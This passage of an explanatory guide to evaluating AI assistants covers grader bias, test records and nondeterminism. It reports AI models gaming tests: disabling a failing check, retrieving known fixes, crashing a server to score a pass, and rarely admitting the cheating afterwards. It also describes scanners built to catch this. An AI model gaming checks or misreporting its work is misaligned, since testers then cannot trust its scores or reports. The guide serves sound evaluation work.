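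Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position 50% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder position bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none.

The shop's grader reads one reply at a time, so it cannot have this bias, but it may have others. To look for them, the team can change something that should not matter, such as adding a friendly closing sentence to replies the clerks failed, and count how many verdicts change.

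Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) instead added harmless padding to answers and found an effect in the better graders. The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible, but a team should not assume that padding has no effect under its own rubric.

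A grader's results on one task are also a poor guide to its results on another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct.

The study's most prominent figure is the gap on MT-Bench, where raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than κ for every model. The researchers attribute this gap to chance, but chance alone cannot explain one so large. With three equally common labels (A, B or a tie), 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77, but the best grader's κ was 0.51. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and κ appears to include them. Reporting κ is still good advice. The study covers models released up to April 2026, with reasoning switched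 off where they had it, so newer graders that reason first may do better.

A grader's explanation helps people check its work, but a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models' judgements often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that model graders can depart from their rubric, so the listed criteria don't fully explain the overall verdict.

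Taking a majority vote helps little if the votes share the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled each grader several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that every vote is wrong on the same items. Extra votes barely improved accuracy. Mixing models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

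### Fixing the grader's version

Suppose the old assistant passed 180 of 200 scenarios under the first version of the rubric. The team then clarifies the rubric and fixes the assistant, and the new assistant passes 188. If 189 of the old assistant's saved outputs also pass under the new rubric, the fix has not raised the score. The team can find this out only by regrading the old outputs.

A newer or larger grading model is not always better. Yang and colleagues tested different graders on the same answers. On one set of answers, moving from the smallest Qwen3 model they tested to the next size raised grading accuracy from 46% to 62%. On another set, the largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest. None of the nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax's models showed a reliable gain.

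The grader's version therefore has to cover the model, the rubric, the settings and the parser, which is the code that extracts the verdict from the model's output. Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate their verdicts, and their parser recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a model's opening verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points during the debates, but the researchers had not saved the raw responses, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from the parser rather than the debate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, recommends storing the full outputs and the parser's version so that a team can parse the outputs again when the code changes.

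A provider can also update a hosted model without announcing it. The shop can check for this by rerunning the grader on the clerks' 100 labelled replies before each comparison. If the error rates have changed, or the provider has retired the old model, the team should validate the grader again and use it to regrade both sets of outputs.

Even an unchanged grader varies a little. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that one of Airbnb's model graders drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, when the improvements the company was looking for were often only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each verdict and reuses it whenever the scenario, output, grader and metric are all the same. More than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical, so reusing verdicts removed a lot of noise from comparisons. However, it also preserves any wrong verdict, so the grader still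 needs to be checked against human judgments.

### Passes earned for the wrong reason

A run can meet the written conditions without showing the ability that the team wanted to test. For example, if the shop's order lookup times out in the $340 coat scenario, the assistant could refer the customer to staff and pass without ever seeing the price. That pass doesn't show whether the assistant follows the refund limit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls results like this "unearned passes". In one of its examples, an agent wrote all seven required tests and they ran successfully, but it put them in a new file when the task called for an existing one.

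Other unearned passes happen when an agent takes a shortcut. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the centre's old test logs for such passes. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grading code without doing the task.

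CAISI found models that looked up existing answers and models that exploited weaknesses in the grading. Cybench asks agents to break into practice systems and find a secret string, and OpenAI's GPT-5 found some of the strings in solutions that people had posted online. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in public software, o3 downloaded later versions of the code that already contained the repair. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but disabled the check instead. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular security flaw, in some tasks to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it went down, and the grading code recorded a success.

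Such passes made up 0.3% of runs on Cybench, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. The true rates could be higher, since the search may have missed some. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every tested model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

The problem is worse with later models in at least some tests. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor ran several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, another set of real bugs, in a standard environment and a stricter one. The stricter environment hid the project's history from the agent and blocked the internet, apart from approved sites for installing software.

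| Model | Standard environment | Stricter environment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | −3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |

The bottom three models finish in the opposite order in the stricter environment. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, falls from second place to last. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, Opus 4.8 drops from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%.

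Cursor also had a model review 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful runs, or about 55% of all the tasks, as having retrieved the known fix. The score fell by only 14 points in the stricter environment, so Opus 4.8 could probably have solved many of those bugs without looking them up. The stricter environment may also have blocked some legitimate research. The 63% figure measures how often successful runs retrieved the fix, so the score from the stricter environment is more useful to a team that wants to know what a model can do unaided.

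How a team scores runs in which the model cheats can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated how long a software task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours when runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. A team should decide how to score cheating before it sees the results, so that the choice isn't influenced by which result looks better.

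### Reading transcripts

A pass rate doesn't show how an agent passed, so somebody has to read the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, whose guide draws on work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and METR, suggest reading a mix of passes and failures, along with runs that hit an error or a limit, scenarios whose results vary between attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the shop's case, a reader would quickly notice the timed-out order lookup. The team could then change the code so that a referral counts as a pass only if the lookup succeeded.

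Runs marked as failures also need to be read, or an engineer may spend a week fixing an assistant that was right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that graders had marked as failures and sorted them into real agent failures, grader mistakes, broken tasks, and runs with too little evidence to tell. The shop can use the same labels.

Reading every transcript by hand soon becomes impractical. The AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from one group of tests, and each transcript was as long as dozens of pages. Teams therefore use scanners, which are programs or models that search transcripts for a particular pattern.

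Dubois and colleagues built a check for refusals after a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench. They read some of the failed runs and found that the model had refused to carry out steps it called too dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, because models phrased them in different ways. The researchers wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and had a model apply it. The grading model chose the right category for 99% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. The check also found agents that gave up by claiming the task was impossible, and the researchers added this behaviour to their definition of an indirect refusal.

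A scanner is a model grader applied to a different question, so it needs the same validation. This should include checking some transcripts that it did not flag, because the flagged ones cannot show what it missed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, such as every use of the internet, and narrowing it after people have reviewed the results. CAISI's scanners became more reliable when they were given each task's intended solution. Narrow questions also help. For *TensorBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks, two models checked all 1,393 runs for four specific tricks, such as weakening an existing test, and did not have to judge whether the code was correct.

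Testers cannot rely on an agent to say whether it cheated. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI uses a validated scanner and has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

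Once a team finds a shortcut, it can block the shortcut, forbid it or do both. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. For CVE-Bench, it also rewrote the instructions, which had banned looking up extra information about a flaw but had not required agents to use that flaw. The new instructions include that requirement and state that crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. The grader has to enforce the rule, or models that break it will score higher than models that follow it. As with any revised scenario, the team must rerun the old version of its system on the new scenario before comparing scores.

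## Recording versions and test conditions

To rerun the old version of the assistant, the invented shop's team needs to know which model, system prompt, refund tool and effort setting it used. Someone may have edited the prompt, the tool or the setting since then, and any of these changes can affect the results. Most of these details are hard to reconstruct later, so the team writes them all down in the test record when it runs the test.

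### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the application. The changes did not affect the company's API, through which other software calls the models directly.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
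|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle | March 26 to April 10 (with a bug) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on the length of replies added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort did slightly worse and was much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default.

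The change to idle sessions was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it to decide what to do next. The engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw the agent repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The bug had gone unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

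The new lines in the system prompt instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a drop on one evaluation out of several could partly be chance. Anthropic also attributes the harm to these lines in combination with other prompt changes.

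The first two changes reached users without a change of model. The third went out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who switched to the new model that day also got a new prompt.

Anthropic had trouble finding the causes, partly because the changes affected different users at different times, which looked like a general and inconsistent decline. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the program reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a build for testing new features instead of the public one. An experiment that ran only inside the company also made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff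 will use the exact public build, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

A test record containing only "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" would have looked the same on March 3, March 5 and April 17, even though the default effort or the system prompt had changed each time.

### A completed record

This is the record of the shop's baseline test, which the team runs before it changes anything. Every entry is invented.

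| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Baseline before the refund fix |
| Date and clock | October 12, 2026, 09:10 to 13:45 UTC; clock in the test database set to October 1, 2026 |
| Model | example-2-2026-08-20 (a snapshot) |
| Provider | The model developer's own API, European servers |
| System prompt | Version 31, full text attached |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, referral to staff; full definitions attached |
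| Document store | Refund policy of September 3, 2026; search index built on September 4 |
| Application build | 5.8.2, the public build, with all experiments switched off |
| Code commit | 7c41e9a |
| Inference settings | Reasoning effort medium, set explicitly; temperature not adjustable |
| Safeguards | Provider's content filter on; refund tool's block on single payments above $200 on |
| Computing limits | 8,000 output tokens and 120 seconds per model call; 20 tool calls per conversation; one retry after a connection error |
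| Scenario set | Version 2.0.0, 201 scenarios |
| Graders | Refund check at commit 19ad03f; reply grader version 4, with its model snapshot, rubric, settings and parser attached |
| Number of runs | 5 per scenario, 1,005 in total |
| Inputs and outputs | Full logs of all runs and all grader verdicts, stored with this record |
| Exclusions | 6 runs lost when the test database went down; run numbers listed; not replaced |
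| Analysis | A scenario's score is the share of its graded runs that passed; a matched pair passes in a given round only if both halves do; results for the 50 evaluation scenarios stay unopened until the fix is finished |

Software should fill in as many of these fields as possible from the requests it actually sends, because a person filling in a form will sooner or later copy an outdated value, such as last week's effort level. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends established testing software such as Inspect, which logs results in a standard way. It also recommends labelling each log with its purpose, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a final result.

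### Snapshots, aliases and providers

A snapshot is a model name fixed to one version, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. If the shop uses an alias, the model may change between the baseline and the recheck. The team may then credit its fix with an improvement that came from the new version, or throw away a good fix because the new version made the results worse.

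The live assistant should use the same snapshot as the tests. If it uses the alias, customers may be talking to a version that nobody at the shop has tested. If the provider's replies include the exact version, the shop's code can log it with every call and raise an alarm when it changes.

Using a snapshot still means trusting the provider not to change it. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, quote OpenAI's assurance that it makes no changes to a pinned model that affect the outputs, but add that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight models through a commercial service and could not verify which weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) had produced the answers. An unannounced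 change to the weights would have looked like ordinary variation between runs.

Some providers return a fingerprint, a short code for the configuration of their servers. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend recording it but point out that it can only reveal a change. A tester cannot use it to restore an old configuration. If the model is downloaded, the tester can instead keep its file and record a checksum, a code calculated from the file that changes if the file does.

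The provider needs its own field because several companies may offer the same model. As the International Network notes, they may accept different lengths of input or use different quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Without the provider's name, a colleague may rerun the test with another provider and get a different result from what looks like the same model.

### The application, its data and its settings

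The record needs the full text of the system prompt and the tool definitions, because someone can edit either without changing its version number. For example, rewriting the description of a refund tool may change how often the model uses it, even if the tool's code stays the same.

The document store affects which answers are right. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 between the two tests. An assistant that refuses a refund on a 20-day-old order is wrong in the first test and right in the second. Without the policy's date, a reader of the results would think the assistant had changed.

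A code commit is a saved state of the source code, and the build is the finished program that runs. The same commit can produce different builds if outside software libraries have changed or somebody has switched on an experiment. Angermeir and colleagues ran into problems with unspecified library versions in six of the 18 sets of research code they examined closely. The record therefore needs to include the commit, the build and any experiments in progress. Otherwise the team may test a different program from the one customers have, as Anthropic's staff did.

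Dates cause a less obvious problem. In one scenario, the $340 coat arrived nine days ago. If the test database stores a fixed delivery date and the team reruns the scenario a month later, the coat will have arrived about 39 days ago, outside a 30-day return period, so the required behaviour will be different. Setting the test database's clock to the same date for every run prevents this, but the record should still include the real date, which may be the only clue that the provider changed something.

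Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting every setting, including those left at their defaults, because defaults such as Claude Code's effort level can change. The International Network adds that testers should record whether safeguards were on and why. If the shop ran its baseline with the refund tool's block off and its recheck with the block on, single refunds above $200 would disappear from the results even if the model requested them as often as before.

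### Limits, exclusions and analysis choices

Sarkar's study shows how much can depend on details that seem too small to write down. Its purpose was to find out whether models give the same answer twice. Each model read a prompt and listed the rules and conditions in it, then did the same again between one and four more times. Sarkar compared the lists from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index:

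J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. If one run lists items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another lists 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five items, so the index is 0.6. Sarkar averaged the index for each model and ranked the models. To check how stable the ranking was, Sarkar drew 10,000 random samples from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and scored and ranked all the models again on each sample.

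| Rank | Model | Prompts | Average index | Draws in which it kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

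Only the bottom two places in the ranking are stable. The rest are unstable because there were so few prompts, and better records would not have changed that. But readers can at least see from the prompt-count column that the first-place model was tested on only three prompts.

An unrecorded choice about how to merge data changed the results further. Sarkar had collected the data in several campaigns, and some models had answered the same prompt in more than one. One merging rule prefers the campaign with the larger budget, which gives the table above. Another keeps the earliest results and uses later ones only to fill gaps. Sarkar had at some point used the second rule without writing it down. Switching between the rules changes the figures for four of the eight models and moves minimax-m2.7 from sixth place to fourth. The share of model and prompt combinations in which every run gave the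 same list is 27.6% under the first rule and 20.5% under the second. Sarkar considers both rules defensible and thinks the mistake was failing to record which one was used.

Time limits can distort results too. Sarkar's software ended any call that exceeded 60 seconds and logged it as a failed connection. An earlier version of the study had concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu could not be reached. Sarkar withdrew this conclusion because the models were more likely still reasoning when the time ran out. Nobody could check, because the provider had retired them by then. In a separate trial of 11 models on one prompt, eight returned unusable answers when limited to 1,500 output tokens and valid ones when allowed 8,000. One of the eight took 77.7 seconds, so the original software would have recorded it as unreachable.

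The shop could make the same mistake by changing which runs it excludes. Suppose that in 100 runs of a difficult scenario, 80 pass, 10 fail and 10 time out. The pass rate is 80% if the team counts time-outs as failures and 89% if it leaves them out. Using one rule for the baseline and the other for the recheck would shift the score by nine points even if the assistant hadn't changed. The team should log time-outs separately from wrong answers and, as with cheating, decide in advance how to count them.

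### When a provider retires a snapshot

Sarkar took the measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. On July 15, the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models. By August 17, ten of the 15 models mentioned in the study were gone, and nobody could repeat the study as designed. Sarkar could still check most of the analysis because the software had saved 293 raw outputs. If only the summary tables had survived, about half the paper would have been impossible to check.

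When a provider announces that it will retire the shop's snapshot, the team should run the old and new snapshots on the same scenario set, including any scenarios added since the last test, while both are available. The team can regrade saved outputs with a new grader later, but it cannot use them to find out how the old snapshot would have handled a scenario it never received.

If the old snapshot is no longer available, the team can run the old system prompt and the fixed one on the new snapshot. This will show whether the fix still makes a difference on the model customers now use, which is probably what the team most needs to know, though it won't reproduce the original baseline.

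Baltes and colleagues advise researchers to include an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, as a point of comparison. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. The shop can also use such a copy to check the test itself. If the copy's score changes more than it usually varies while its file, software and machine stay the same, the scenarios, the application or the grading has probably changed.

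### Keeping records private

Complete logs of real conversations would contain customers' names, addresses and orders. The shop avoids most of this problem by filling its test database with invented customers, so it can keep full test logs without storing anyone's personal data.

The scenario built from the customer's complaint is harder because it starts from a real conversation. The team should replace each personal detail with an invented one of the same form, then run the new version to check that the failure still occurs. A careless replacement can remove the cause of the failure, for instance if the customer left a digit out of an order number and the team replaces it with a complete one. The record should describe what the team replaced. If the team needs the original conversation while it investigates, it can keep it in a restricted folder with a deletion date.

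The team can record more than it publishes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), favours openness by default but lists information to withhold from the public, including working attack methods and test items that could end up in a model's training data. It suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer who has to fix the problem. The shop could send its successful attack messages to the model's provider and publish only a description of them. Its own record should still contain the messages word for word, since the team needs the exact wording to recheck the attacks.

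### What the guidance asks for

The International Network's July 2026 document has the most directly usable list of what evaluators should record: the model version, provider, code commit, inference settings, prompt templates, scoring configuration, and full logs of both the tested model and any grading model. The document doesn't cover agents, so the shop has to add its own fields for tools, documents and the application build.

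The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. NIST released it as a draft on January 30, 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. The Network's July document still links to that draft, and NIST's page about the draft mentions no final version.

Baltes and colleagues say that a research paper must give the exact version of the model or tool, the date of the study and every setting the researchers chose that affects the output. They recommend that it also give default values and any fingerprints or checksums. If a commercial provider withholds some of this information, researchers should report what they can see and acknowledge what is missing. Because exact reproduction is often impossible, reviewers are asked to judge whether the researchers made reasonable efforts.

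The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, but the chapter does not prescribe a list of fields to record. A company can demonstrate reproducibility by, for example, having an independent party repeat the evaluation or securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. The company must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

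The requirement covers full assessments of systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, but not the lighter tests that companies run in between. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the Commission can take enforcement action from August 2, 2026. None of this binds the shop, but the definition of reproducibility is a good way to check whether its record is complete.

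### How published records fall short

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published research that had used language models. They started with 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Code and data that looked complete were available for 18 of the 69, but only five of those turned out to be usable. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They could partly reproduce two of the studies but could not fully reproduce any.

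Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment. Eight did not name the model used. Only 29 gave the temperature, while 50 reported their prompts. Among the 18 more promising papers, ten had code that did not specify the exact model version.

The rerun results varied widely. The table compares a few published figures with the range that Angermeir and colleagues estimated would contain 95% of reruns.

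| Study | Measure | Published | Range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Python programs translated correctly | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Pan and colleagues | Go programs translated correctly | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Share of reported security flaws that were real | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy in detecting security flaws | 51.8% | 50.3% to 53.8% |

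Pan and colleagues did not say which version of GPT-4 they used, so the auditors chose gpt-4-0613. Nobody can therefore tell whether the gap of roughly 30 points comes from a different version or from something else in the set-up. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiment only twice. Their 75.2% counts as reproducible because it lies inside the range, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence.

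Some of the failures may also be due to substitutions the auditors made. Siddiq and colleagues did state in their paper that they used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their released code didn't specify the version, and the auditors ran a later one, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Of the 26 published values the auditors checked, 21 fell outside the range of the reruns. This shows that the results did not carry over to the later version, but not whether they could be reproduced on the original.

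Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that papers were easier to reproduce when they gave the exact model version. But five reruns were unlikely to reveal a difference, so this is weak evidence against recording the version. Most of the obstacles they met were ordinary gaps in record-keeping, such as missing scripts. The only obstacle specific to commercial language models was that providers had retired models used in at least four of the 18 papers.

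Official checks had not prevented these problems. Half of the papers with the ACM's badge for reusable research materials no longer met its requirements about a year after receiving it. The shop can test its own record more directly by asking a colleague who did not run the baseline to repeat ten scenarios using only the record. Each question the colleague has to ask indicates a missing field.

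## Why the same test gives different results

A colleague who repeats ten of the invented shop's scenarios from a complete record may still get different results on two. The cause may be the random draw that picks each token, rounding in the provider's computers, the machines and databases the assistant works with, or an unannounced change by the provider. The shop can control some of these causes but only measure the others.

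### Sampling and seeds

Above temperature 0, the decoder chooses each token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. In the earlier refund example at temperature 1, looking up the order had a probability of 0.637 and escalating the case had 0.202. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end, so a number below 0.637 selects the lookup and one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects the escalation. If the seed produces 0.70 at this point, the assistant escalates the case, and it will do so again in every rerun with that seed as long as nothing else has changed.

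A fix can change the model's probabilities, so the same seed can give a different result. Suppose an engineer adds a sentence to the system prompt and the probability that the assistant looks up the order rises from 0.637 to 0.71. A random draw of 0.70, which did not select the lookup before, now does. The behaviour has changed completely with this seed, but over many seeds the assistant looks up the order only about 7 percentage points more often. A team that tests with a single seed cannot tell a small shift from a complete fix.

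The seed also affects nothing except the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it cannot keep a web page or database row the same, prevent a time-out, or make a provider's servers process a request the same way twice. Even the draws match from run to run only if the program makes the same number of them in the same order.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

At temperature 0 the model doesn't choose tokens at random, but the scores it computes for them can still change slightly between runs. Computers usually round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

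In an invented example, the computer keeps three significant digits and the assistant is choosing between two tokens. One starts a refund and has a score of 2.50. The other starts a referral to staff, and its score is the sum of 2.49 and four copies of 0.004.

| Order | Additions | Referral score | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 2.49 + 0.004 = 2.494, which rounds to 2.49; the same happens three more times | 2.49 | Refund |
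| Small numbers first | The four small numbers make 0.016; 2.49 + 0.016 = 2.506, which rounds to 2.51 | 2.51 | Referral |

The inputs are identical and nothing is random, yet the assistant pays the customer in one case and refers the request in the other. Real models add thousands of numbers and often keep more digits in intermediate steps, but their final scores can still be coarse. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how far rounding moved the gap between the scores of a small model's two best tokens. The smallest change they saw was 0.0625 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models; about 0.008 in FP16, another 16-bit format; and about a millionth in FP32, a 32-bit format.

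*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the order of additions usually changes because of the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core of the GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, can work through whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds up the parts, which changes the order. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. People often blame the GPU instead, because it does many additions at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers each time.

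Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements fit this explanation. They ran each text through a model twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always agreed. In FP16, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in all 62 cases the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all steps were that close.

One changed token is enough to make two texts diverge. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses split further after that.

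Long outputs are therefore more likely to change than short ones. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed 197 of roughly 30,000 tokens, or about 0.65%. If every token had this chance of changing, an answer of 119 tokens, the average length in that test, would have a 54% chance of differing somewhere. In the test, 53.8% of answers differed. At the same rate, an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would almost certainly differ.

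### How much the scores move

Different wording does not matter to the shop if the assistant still takes the right action. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the final scores change. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems. The first two models in the table reason at length before answering.

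| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point variation amounts to fewer than three questions, because AIME'24 has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. A model with an even chance of getting each question right would vary by about as much. The true figure is probably lower, since the model presumably solves some of the questions every time, and 12 configurations give only a rough estimate. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point.

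The answers changed far more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of this model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The length of its AIME'24 answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, which matters when testing for cost or speed.

Rounding affects runs with sampling too. At temperature 0.7 and in FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same average accuracy on AIME'24 in all six configurations that Yuan and colleagues compared, presumably because the random draws were the same. In BF16 its averages differed, so rounding had changed the results despite the repeated draws. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times on GPUs from NVIDIA and Huawei. They found that a token's probability hardly moved if it was close to 0 or 1, but moved noticeably if it was between about 0.1 and 0.9. The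 size of the effect was similar for every model and GPU. A model that gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step will therefore repeat its output more reliably than one that often splits it among several.

These studies do not identify a safe batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches and Fu and colleagues found more in large ones, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size made almost no difference to the size of the rounding errors. They also found that one model's scores did not change at all when the texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, in batches of 8 or 16, more than half of the steps showed a change. A tester who tried only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same results.

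### Deterministic serving

Someone who runs the model on their own machines can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The new routines are slower. A smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the normal software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built a deterministic mode on this work. The outputs may still change with a different GPU type or software version, so both belong in the test record.

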